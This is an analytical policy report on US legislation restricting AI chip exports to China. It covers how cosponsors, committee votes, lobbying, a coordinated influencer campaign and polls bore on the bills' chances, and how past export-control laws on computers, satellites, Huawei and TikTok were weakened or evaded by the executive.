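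An older study by Wilson and Young (1997) found a narrower benefit. As Harbridge-Yong and colleagues summarize it, having many cosponsors can signal expertise and help a bill succeed in committee. That would not help much in the later stages, where several chip bills have stalled.

Colleagues may learn more from who cosponsors a bill early than from how many members cosponsor it. Kessler and Krehbiel (1996), in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, studied when House members signed on to bills in the Congress of 1993 to 1995. The timing was more consistent with early cosponsors signaling to other members than with their advertising to voters. Fong, in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, used committee assignments made partway through a session to test whether colleagues follow a member's lead once that member gains expertise. He found that such cues explain a substantial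 share of all voting decisions and cross party lines.

*Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) examined the letters that members send to ask colleagues for support. It found that endorsements from well-connected interest groups helped bills gain cosponsors, particularly when members still knew little about the bills.

### Six senators and their committees

Senator Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. That is close to the even split associated with the best results in the research. The table shows where all six senators sit.

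| Senator | Banking Committee | Armed Services Committee | Other relevant role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Banks, R-Indiana | Yes | Yes | Led the GAIN AI Act with Warren |
| Elizabeth Warren, D-Massachusetts | Yes, as senior Democrat | Yes | Led the GAIN AI Act with Banks |
| Tom Cotton, R-Arkansas | No | Yes | Chairs the Intelligence Committee; leads the Senate's Chip Security Act |
| Jeanne Shaheen, D-New Hampshire | No | Yes | Senior Democrat on Foreign Relations |
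| Pete Ricketts, R-Nebraska | Yes | No | Sits on Foreign Relations; leads the Senate's MATCH Act |
| Catherine Cortez Masto, D-Nevada | Yes | No | Sits on the Finance Committee |

The bill's six sponsors are far short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so their number alone is almost no guide to its chances. But all six sit on at least one of the two committees that mattered most, with four on Banking and four on Armed Services. Cotton and Ricketts also led the other two chip bills, so the sponsors had good reason to push for all three together instead of competing for a place in the package.

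Roger Wicker included the bill in his package of amendments about eleven weeks after Banks introduced it, apparently without a vote in the Banking Committee. That suggests the positions its sponsors held helped the bill more than another dozen cosponsors from unrelated committees would have.

However, their positions could not guarantee that the bill would stay in. Banks and Warren sat on the same two committees in 2025, when they got the GAIN AI Act into Wicker's package, but negotiators removed it. None of the sponsors in either year was the chair of Banking or one of the two leaders of Armed Services, so they could get a proposal in front of the people who decide but could not make the decision themselves.

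The negotiators also named the final bill's State Department division after Shaheen, according to the US House of Representatives text. This probably reflects her standing as a retiring senator more than her influence over the chip provisions.

### A partisan list with a chairman at the top

The House version, H.R. 6875, looked much weaker by the usual measure because its sponsor, Brian Mast, and all six original cosponsors were Republicans. Yet the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 34 days after its introduction, because Mast chaired the committee and could schedule the markup.

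His cosponsors also held useful committee posts. Rick Crawford chairs the House Intelligence Committee, and John Moolenaar chairs the House's select committee on competition with China. Bill Huizenga, Young Kim and Keith Self sit on Foreign Affairs, and Darin LaHood sits on Intelligence. Crawford's position became more relevant in December, when his committee arranged to question Jensen Huang in private on the 10th, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

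The original cosponsor list also did not reflect most of the support the bill could win. Democrats began supporting the bill after Mast added the ban on the most powerful chips, so the January vote was far more bipartisan than the December list. A one-party list can mean that the other party objects, or just that the sponsor has not yet negotiated with it. Later cosponsors and amendments at markup help distinguish between these two explanations.

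### What a vote of 42 to 2 shows

The committee approved Mast's revised bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Khawam reads the vote and the Senate sponsors' plans for a companion bill as a sign that Congress was ready to assert itself. That is a reasonable conclusion about the committee, where neither party was organizing against the bill. Support among those voting yes or no was 95 percent, far above the two-thirds a bill needs under the House's fast procedure.

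But the 42 members make up less than a tenth of the House, and they cannot bring a bill to a vote there. The Remote Access Security Act waited nine months for a House vote after the same committee approved it unanimously. Mast's bill does not appear to have had its own House vote.

A committee vote is also a poor guide to whether support would survive a veto, since members of the president's party may back a bill and then refuse to help override him. Whether the bill is part of a larger one may matter more. In 2019, the Senate failed to override President Trump's vetoes of three resolutions against arms sales. When he vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, the House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, close to the margins by which they first passed it. Congress could more easily override a president who dislikes a chip ban if the ban were in the defense bill.

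The committee's vote gave Mast evidence of bipartisan support in the final negotiations, but it did not bind anyone to his text. The 42 members who voted yes supported a ban with no end date, while the version in the December defense bill lasts "at least 18 months", according to Banks. Their votes therefore do not show support for the December version.

Committee margins also did not predict how far these four chip bills would get. The MATCH Act had more opponents in committee than the AI OVERWATCH Act or the Chip Security Act, but all three were included in the defense bill's text. The Remote Access Security Act had the most lopsided committee vote of the four and still had not become law.

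### The coalitions for and against

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act agree more on its restrictions than on the reasons for them. Republican China hawks such as Mast, Banks and Cotton want to keep computing power from the Chinese military. Democrats such as Warren share that concern and also want to limit what the president can trade away in negotiations with Beijing.

*S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the national security advocacy group FDD Action, describes the bill's ban as codifying "President Trump's prohibition" on exporting the most capable chips. Republicans can therefore present a vote for the bill as support for Trump's policy, while Democrats can present it as a check on him. A ban on the H200 would be much harder to present both ways, because Trump has chosen to allow its sale.

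FDD Action endorsed the Senate bill on the day Banks introduced it, the stage when outside support seems to help most. It argued that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, it would gain computing power that its own factories could not match before 2028 or 2029. That is a good argument for capping the number of chips, but S. 4456 sets no cap. The scenario also assumes more than three times as many chips as BIS is known to have approved.

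Khawam reports that American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, praised the bill as "how America First policy looks". Support like this matters to Republicans who worry that voting for the bill will look disloyal to the president. Later in the year, Scissors and Wong (2026), scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, treated Nvidia's troubles as a reason for Congress to act. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

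AI developers are divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". But OpenAI and Google belong to a trade association that opposed the Chip Security Act. Khawam notes that developers also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because they compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from American chips.

Chipmakers have the opposite interest. Khawam estimates that the ban would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips come out, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied against it. The main technology and semiconductor associations also opposed one or more of the chip bills. David Sacks was the best-known critic inside the administration.

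Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle could qualify for the bill's exemption for trusted American companies, so they would have less reason than Nvidia to fight the bill. There is no public evidence, however, that the exemption changed any company's position.

Business opposition did not decide what went into the December defense bill. Negotiators included chip measures that limit what American chipmakers can sell, along with a ban on Chinese vehicles that protects carmakers from competitors. General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the ban, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

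### The social media campaign of January 2026

A few days before the committee's January vote, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier, attacked Mast's bill on social media within a two-day span. Khawam reports that their posts shared phrases and arguments, and that two contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". This suggests that at least some of the influencers copied from a common source.

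A Republican chairman introduced the bill with only Republican cosponsors. Its review procedure would have let Congress block a chip sale that BIS wanted to license, but it gave no one in Congress the power to approve a sale. Several posts wrongly presented the bill as a Democratic project that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China.

The publication Model Republic documented the pattern and found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had coordinated undisclosed paid political campaigns. It did not identify a funder. Mast blamed Nvidia and wrote that Huang and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. Nvidia had a financial interest in defeating the bill, and Huang had publicly opposed it, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

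The public therefore does not know who organized the posts, whether anyone paid for them, or how much. A shared source of wording also does not prove payment, because advocacy groups often send supporters suggested text for free.

The committee approved the bill by 40 votes despite the campaign. The campaign may have been aimed at others, such as House leaders or White House staff, but nobody has shown that it affected them. For someone judging the bill's chances, the posts were mainly evidence that an opponent thought it had a real chance of passing.

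### What the polls measured

The public favors limits on chip sales to China, though the margin depends on the question. The Reagan Institute polled Americans in the days after the November midterm elections for its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026). IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57 percent supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, while 36 percent opposed them. Asked about priorities for semiconductor trade, 64 percent chose preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, and 24 percent chose letting American companies sell their technology abroad.

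Banks told a defense forum on 5 December that "over 60 per cent" of Americans believe the country shouldn't send its highest-end chips to China. In the survey, 57 percent held that view when asked about the most advanced chips. He may have been thinking of the 64 percent figure, which came from a question that asked people to choose between two priorities and didn't mention a ban.

The Reagan Institute had asked similar questions a year earlier. In its *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), 65 percent supported strict limits and 31 percent opposed them, while 55 percent gave more weight to China's military than to American sales and 36 percent did the opposite. According to the institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), pollsters interviewed 2,507 adults by telephone and online but asked only about half of them each of these questions, which gave a margin of error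 of 2.8 points.

| Question | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China? | 65% support, 31% oppose | 57% support, 36% oppose |
| Which should come first in semiconductor trade policy? | 55% China's military, 36% American sales | 64% China's military, 24% American sales |

If the 2026 samples were about the same size, sampling alone would be unlikely to produce a change of more than 4 points. Support for strict limits fell by 8 points, while the share putting security first rose by 9. It would be odd for opinion to move in both directions at once, but the wording of the second question may explain it. In 2025 it asked about preventing China's military from "developing advanced AI", and IANS describes the 2026 version as asking about a Chinese military advantage. The fall in support for limits may also reflect lower support for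 American engagement abroad in general, which the 2026 survey also found.

Neither question measured support for the AI OVERWATCH Act. Someone could support strict limits and want BIS to keep refusing licenses for Blackwell chips, as it already did, but oppose writing those limits into law. The questions also did not cover the H200, the chip at the center of the dispute between Congress and the administration.

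The AI Policy Institute, which favors tighter AI rules, polled 1,023 likely voters online about the bills on 18 June, with a margin of error of 3.9 points (AIPI, 2026). Respondents preferred restricting advanced chip sales "when national security requires it" to maximizing exports, by 64 to 25 percent. That wording makes restriction easy to support because it includes the premise that security requires it, but people disagree about whether selling a particular chip harms security at all.

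The same poll found 63 percent in favor of the MATCH Act and 14 percent against. Republicans supported it by 77 to 7 and Democrats by 59 to 17. In its questionnaire, AIPI told respondents that companies in allied countries would have to follow the same rules as American companies when selling chipmaking equipment to China, but did not mention the allies' objections or the cost to toolmakers. Even so, 23 percent were unsure, which suggests that many voters had no settled opinion for members of Congress to worry about.

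Polls were also poor predictors of what negotiators would do. Support for strict limits was 65 percent about a month before negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and 57 percent in 2026, when they kept a ban on the most advanced chips.

### Signs to look for, from most to least useful

The signs below are ranked by how well they matched the removal of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and the inclusion of the three chip bills in the December 2026 text.

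1. White House officials lobby openly against the provision during the negotiations. They did so in 2025, and no similar public campaign was reported in 2026. Criticism from a single adviser months earlier is a weaker sign, since Sacks's attack on the AI OVERWATCH Act early in 2026 did not keep it out.
2. The provision would stop something the president is doing or about to do. This was true of the GAIN AI Act but not of the chip ban in the 2026 package. The MATCH Act fits less well, because it would restrict some equipment sales that are now legal.
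3. The chairs of both committees of jurisdiction accept the text. House Foreign Affairs had approved all three bills in 2026, and Tim Scott gave his consent in December. This sign would rank higher if Scott's position on the GAIN AI Act were known, and if his consent in 2026 had come more than five days before the text.
4. The sponsors come from both parties and sit on the right committees. This helped predict which proposals would get into the Senate's package, but not which would stay in the final bill.
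5. Large companies oppose the provision. Nvidia fought the chip limits in both years, with opposite results.
6. The provision has large vote totals, many cosponsors or good polls. The Senate passed the defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act with 77 votes, and 369 House members voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which then stalled.

This ranking rests on very few cases. The three bills of 2026 went through the negotiations together, so they count as little more than one case, and Congress had not yet passed the text containing them. A sign that pointed toward success or failure at random each year would still match both years' results one time in four. With six such signs, the chance that at least one would match both years is about 82 percent. The top two signs have some further support because they also fit the removal of the ZTE penalties in 2018.

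## Checking whether the limits hold after enactment

A statutory limit binds when officials who want to approve a sale refuse it because of the law. The chip ban in the December defense bill would be hard to judge this way until an administration wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China, because BIS already refuses to license them. Earlier laws on computers, satellites and Huawei are easier to assess because presidents worked under them for years. A newer example is the law on the sale of TikTok, which a president openly declined to enforce.

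### A computing limit that rose 95-fold

Starting in 1996, the Clinton administration let companies sell fairly powerful computers without a license to civilian buyers in about 50 countries. This group, called Tier 3, included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Officials measured computing speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. Between those levels, the exporter decided whether the buyer was military or civilian.

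In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licenses, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Congress responded in the fiscal 1998 defense act, enacted that November, by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

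The law affected sales quickly. Agencies reviewed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999 and objected to 101. Commerce approved 16 of those sales, denied 6 and returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which GAO treats as blocking the export. So about 9 percent of the proposed sales did not go ahead as planned. Some of the 79 sales had fallen through, and in other cases the exporter substituted a computer below 2,000 MTOPS.

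A little over three years after Congress set its limit for high-performance computers, a fast desktop could exceed it. Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* cites Intel figures of 930 to 2,630 MTOPS for the Pentium III, a common processor in personal computers by 2001. Presidents raised the limit five times by March 2002.

| Announced | New threshold (MTOPS) | Took effect | Required wait |
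|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 23 January 2000 | 180 days |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 | 180 days |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 26 February 2001 | 180 days |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | 60 days |

The waiting period slowed the executive branch more than any other part of the law. In *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), the White House objected that six months was too long when technology changed so quickly, and asked Congress for one month. *HR 3680*, a House bill, would have cut the wait from 180 days to 30. Congress settled on 60 in October 2000. With the shorter wait, the 28,000 threshold lasted only 22 days before the next one replaced it.

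Between November 1997 and March 2002 the threshold doubled about every eight months. Ordinary processors improved at roughly half that pace, based on the White House's figure of an eightfold gain in the four years from 1996. A threshold that kept up with processors alone would have reached about 19,000 MTOPS by 2002, a tenth of the actual figure. Much of the difference came from machines with many processors and from clusters, which are ordinary computers linked to work on one problem. When the license threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, people had already built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). In January 2001 the White House (2001) based the 85,000 threshold on what buyers could achieve by networking computers that needed no license.

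By then the administration had concluded that it could no longer control computer hardware effectively. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) stated that the administration would prefer to remove most of the controls but that the 1998 act still required some of them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the House refused to repeal the requirements in May 2003, by 217 votes to 207. So the statute did bind the executive in one sense, by keeping in force a control that the executive wanted to abolish.

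In 2001 the administration set the notification threshold at the same level as the ordinary license threshold, 85,000 MTOPS. Exporters already had to apply for a license above that level, so they no longer had to file a separate notice (Federal Register, 2001). The ten-day review that Congress had created remained in the law but no longer applied to any sales.

### What Congress got from the required reports

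Each report on a new threshold had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, every significant military use of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate. Every increase in the table took effect anyway, because the law imposed no consequence for a poor report.

The report behind the 190,000 threshold predicted that computers of that power would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making such a machine. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. AMD and Nvidia have a similar interest in persuading BIS that Chinese buyers can get comparable chips elsewhere.

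In 2006 the president replaced MTOPS with a new formula for measuring computer performance and set a new threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 could now go to countries such as China without a license. The president's report had not mentioned these computers. The Defense Department replied that nobody could list every military use of such a fast-changing technology. That objection to the law is reasonable, but the administration had not asked Congress to change the law.

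The new formula also shows how a definition written into law can become outdated. In 2001 the White House said the act required it to keep using MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought a replacement might need Congress's approval. The text of the act in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, last amended in 2000, still refers to MTOPS. The AI OVERWATCH Act's sponsors guarded against this problem in S. 4456 by specifying the formula as it stood on 1 January 2026.

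Commerce also failed to complete the inspections that the 1998 act required for every computer above the threshold after delivery. It had checked only 104 of the 390 exported in the first year. Of the 286 it had not checked, 187 had gone to China, which had refused such visits until June 1998. The agreement reached that month did not cover every computer. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700, although that included machines no longer advanced enough to need controls. The Chip Security Act could run into the same obstacle if Commerce chose inspections over location signals.

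A fixed threshold may hold up better for AI chips than it did for computers. Companies sold personal computers by the million in the 1990s, and mass-market products are hard to control. Only a few companies design the leading AI chips, and Chinese factories still cannot make comparable ones in the quantities Chinese developers want. But buyers can cluster AI chips, as they could computers. About 23 H200s have the processing power of 10 B200s, so a Chinese company that could buy enough H200s could make up for much of what the ban withheld. The replacement would be imperfect because large groups of weaker chips need more power and faster links. The Defense Department likewise found in 2001 that a cluster of computers did not match a single powerful machine.

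### Satellites: a limit that held for almost 14 years

Congress gave presidents far less discretion in the fiscal 1999 defense act. It acted after a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough For U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, is the State Department's rules for weapons exports. Section 1513 moved all commercial satellites and related items from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list, as printed in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*. The section had no performance threshold that a president could raise and no expiry date. It took effect on 15 March 1999 and did not cover licenses issued earlier.

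Presidents could still approve individual sales, but they could not return satellites to the looser rules. The limit held until January 2013, when President Obama signed a defense act that repealed it. Manufacturers argued for much of that time that the limit was ruining them.

Estimates of the American satellite industry's losses vary widely. *AIA Welcomes Long-Awaited Congressional Action on Satellite Export Control Reform*, from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that campaigned for repeal, reports that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 65 percent to as low as 30 percent. Breaking Defense cites a drop from about 70 percent to under 30 percent by 2008, along with the industry's estimate of $21 billion in lost revenue between 1999 and 2009. The Space Review estimated the losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. The difference in periods is unlikely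 to explain such a large gap between the dollar estimates.

A falling market share also doesn't prove that the law caused the fall. Orders dropped during a downturn in the telecommunications industry, and a commentary in Via Satellite (2008) also blamed American companies' own outsourcing. The best evidence that the law hurt American manufacturers is how their foreign competitors behaved. The European manufacturer Alcatel announced a satellite free of parts covered by the American rules, and its market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004. Some European companies advertised their freedom from American controls, as CSIS notes. American manufacturers therefore probably lost some sales because of the law, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from those of other causes.

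Repeal may not have brought the customers back. William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the market share was "permanently lost". By then he led a trade group that favored fewer export restrictions, so he was not a neutral source. But buyers who have redesigned products around other suppliers have little reason to return.

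Chipmakers can cite this history, but the satellite law was broader than the AI OVERWATCH Act. It put exports to almost every country, including close allies, under munitions rules, while the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban covers China and a few other adversaries. The MATCH Act resembles the satellite law more closely because it also affects allies' trade.

The repeal was only partial. Section 1261 of the fiscal 2013 act let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, subject to restrictions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. Congress still prohibited exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, though the president could waive the ban case by case. Most commercial satellites moved back in 2014. Congress took almost 14 years to correct a rule that applied to friends and adversaries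 alike, which is a good argument for giving such rules an expiry date or at least a narrow list of countries.

### Huawei: a fixed listing and flexible licenses

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that American suppliers needed licenses to sell to it. President Trump soon suggested that he might ease the restrictions as part of a trade deal. Congress answered with section 1260I of the fiscal 2020 defense act. The secretary of commerce could not remove Huawei from the list without certifying to Congress that:

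- Huawei had resolved the charges that led to its listing;
- it had resolved any other charges of violating US sanctions;
- regulations sufficiently restricted trade that threatened American telecommunications networks;
- the department had reduced other threats from Huawei as far as possible.

Huawei has remained on the list. The conditions for removal may have discouraged presidents from trying, but no president is known to have tried and failed, so the conditions' effect is uncertain.

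The limits did not stop licensed sales to Huawei. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021 show that Huawei's suppliers received 113 licenses, worth about $61 billion, in less than six months. The licenses allowed sales up to that value, and actual shipments may have been much smaller. In 2024 the Commerce Department revoked some licenses, including ones for Intel and Qualcomm chips. Officials loosened and then tightened Huawei's supplies without changing its legal status.

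Selling part of the business was another way around the listing. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020 to a group of buyers that included a company backed by the city of Shenzhen. Honor was not on the Entity List, so it could buy American components that Huawei could not.

The ban in S. 4456 is stronger than section 1260I because it would control the licensing decision. The ban does not cover the H200, so BIS could keep that chip on its list, still require a license and approve almost every application, much as it did for Huawei's suppliers.

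### How an administration can weaken a law in force

A certification is the easiest requirement to satisfy on paper. Section 1512 of the fiscal 1999 defense act requires the president to make one at least 15 days before any export to China of equipment or technology useful for missiles. It must state that the export will not harm the American space launch industry and will not measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities. President Clinton used the statute's wording to certify exports of satellite fuels and separation systems in *An Export to the People's Republic of China* (White House, 1999). President Bush used it again for two million pounds of graphite in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Certifying Exports to the People's Republic of China* (2006), and President Obama used it for more graphite and some industrial mixers in *Message to the Congress Certifying Exports to the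 People's Republic of China* (2009).

The letters told the public what was going to China, but their identical wording doesn't show how carefully officials reviewed the exports, because the same sentences would satisfy the law however much analysis officials did. Obama later delegated the certification to the Commerce Department. According to Export Law Blog, the certification comes after officials have approved the export, so it mostly records their decision. The written analysis that S. 4456 requires would give committees more to check, if the December text kept it.

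Officials can also fail to issue the rules a law needs. Since 2018, ECRA has required the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", but it set no deadline. BIS first asked for comments on foundational technologies in August 2020, and in 2022 it stopped distinguishing between the two categories. BIS controlled some new technologies during those years, but without a deadline, Congress could not easily show that the agency had broken the law by a given date. The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act improves on this by setting a one-year deadline, although missing it would carry no automatic penalty.

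Officials could also loosen the limits through how they interpret definitions. For example, BIS could accept a renamed older chip as one "first marketed" before 2026. Chipmakers have a strong incentive to request this treatment, and BIS's decision might appear only in a letter that the manufacturer has no reason to publish.

Waivers are more visible, but presidents can come to use them routinely. After the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, Congress suspended exports of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets but let the president waive the suspension in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton repeatedly issued waivers. In the fiscal 1999 defense act, Congress kept the waiver but required a justification covering 13 subjects, from effects on jobs to the satellite's military features. Each waiver then took more work, but the legal test for granting one was no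 stricter. Adding a waiver to the chip ban would weaken the ban more than shortening it by a few months would.

### TikTok and the choice not to enforce

The most direct way for a president to avoid a law's limits is not to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the American business by 19 January 2025. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app or face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified that a sale was well advanced and binding agreements were in place. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

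Three days later President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause four more times that year without making the certification. The attorney general wrote to companies including Apple and Google that they had not broken the law and that the government was giving up its claims against them. A new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026, about a year after the deadline, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Trump did not meet the conditions Congress had set for a delay, though he could argue that the delay produced a sale without cutting off millions of users.

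A president would find it harder to leave a chip ban unenforced than the TikTok ban. TikTok was already operating, so it stayed available when the government did nothing. But a manufacturer cannot lawfully ship a controlled chip to China until BIS issues a license. To allow sales, the administration would have to issue a license that the statute forbade or promise not to prosecute exporters who shipped without one.

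Companies might not trust such a promise. Apple and Google restored TikTok to their stores in February 2025 only after receiving written assurances. Willful violations of ECRA can bring prison sentences, and the government generally has five years to bring a case. A company that shipped banned chips in 2027 could therefore face prosecution in 2031 under another president. H.R. 8202, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would extend that period to ten years. An exporter would have a better defense with a license, even one issued in defiance of the law, than with a promise, because it could claim to have relied on the government's approval.

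A lack of enforcement is more likely to weaken the rules on smuggling and location checks. BIS could issue every rule on time but investigate few violations, and plausibly blame a shortage of agents. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agency was choosing not to enforce the rules or doing its best with too little money.

### Who could take the government to court

Anyone suing BIS faces two obstacles. ECRA exempts the agency's work under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions and order agencies to make overdue ones. Federal courts also require the person suing to have standing, meaning a concrete injury that BIS caused and that a ruling could remedy.

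Despite the exemption, a company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its legal powers, but the second claim rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made that second claim when it challenged its place on the Entity List. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA ruled out ordinary review, and that the company was unlikely to show the clear violation needed to win without it. The Supreme Court described the standard in similarly strict terms in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), requiring a challenger to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

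This gives Congress a reason to prefer a flat ban to a certification. If BIS licensed a chip with a TPP of 36,000 despite a ban that began at 21,000, a court could compare the two numbers. To review BIS's certification that an H200 sale would not harm national security, a court would have to second-guess a judgment that judges usually leave to the executive.

It would still be hard to find someone with standing to sue. Nvidia and AMD have a clear financial injury when BIS refuses a license, but they benefit when it approves licenses too freely. An American AI company could claim that sales to China delayed its own chip orders or helped a competitor. But it would have to show that stopping the sales would get its chips delivered sooner, and it would be challenging sales by a supplier it depends on.

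Individual members of Congress almost certainly could not sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members who had voted against the Line Item Veto Act could not challenge it, because the loss of legislative power they complained of fell on Congress as a whole. The appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), when members accused the president of fighting in Yugoslavia without authorization. It noted that Congress had other ways to stop him, such as cutting off funds.

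A full chamber has a better chance, though the law is unsettled. In 2015 a federal judge let the House sue over health care payments that it said Congress had never funded, but dismissed its claim that the administration was carrying out other parts of the health care law incorrectly. An appeals court accepted a similar House claim over border wall money in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision after the dispute ended. By this reasoning, a spending rider against chip licenses would give the House stronger grounds to sue than the ban in the defense bill. The House would also need a majority willing to bring the case, which is unlikely when the president's party controls it.

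Courts are especially reluctant to order enforcement. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) established that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to act against a violator. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests. Congress could narrow ECRA's exemption by allowing suits over chip licenses, but it could not remove the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs show an injury.

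Committees have more practical ways to get information. The appeals court in Washington held in 2020 that a House committee had standing to enforce its subpoena. ECRA also lets the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee request confidential licensing records. The full committee may publish them if it decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. Publication would not cancel a license, but it is the most likely way for the public to learn that BIS had issued one.

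### What to look for if the chip package becomes law

The final text decides which of these checks apply. The dates assume that the president signs the bill on 20 December 2026.

- **Old licenses.** If the act terminates existing approvals, BIS should notify the holders promptly, and Nvidia and AMD would probably report any significant loss to investors. If it does not, H200 shipments under the 2026 approvals would not be evidence of evasion.
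- **The strategy.** Readers should compare the document with the list of required subjects, as GAO did with the computer reports. A thin strategy delivered within days would suggest that officials wanted to start the clock on any freeze or fixed thresholds. Members could ask GAO to review it even if the act doesn't require a review.
- **Certifications.** The number of certifications should match the number of licenses for covered chips. Committees can check whether the supporting analysis changes with the buyer and the quantity. If the same paragraphs support a sale of 500 chips and a sale of 75,000, BIS is probably treating the requirement as a formality.
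- **Denials.** A low number of denials would not mean that the ban had failed, because companies seldom apply for licenses they know they cannot get. A single approval for a restricted chip would be much stronger evidence. Sudden growth in Nvidia's Chinese revenue, a renamed older chip or a notice raising the thresholds would each justify a request for the licensing records.
- **Rules and deadlines.** If the final act keeps the committee's one-year limit, the Chip Security Act's main rule would be due by 20 December 2027. If it keeps the MATCH Act's original 150 days, the Netherlands and Japan would have until 19 May 2027 to match American controls. After each date, the test is whether the Commerce Department has issued a rule that companies must obey.
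- **Promises not to enforce.** An executive order pausing the law, or a letter assuring exporters that they will not face penalties, would repeat the TikTok method.
- **The expiry date.** An 18-month ban could end on 20 June 2028. The fiscal 2029 defense bill will probably not pass until that December, so supporters who want to avoid a gap should try to put an extension in the fiscal 2028 bill, which Congress is likely to finish around the end of 2027. If that bill passes without one, they will have about six months to find another vehicle.
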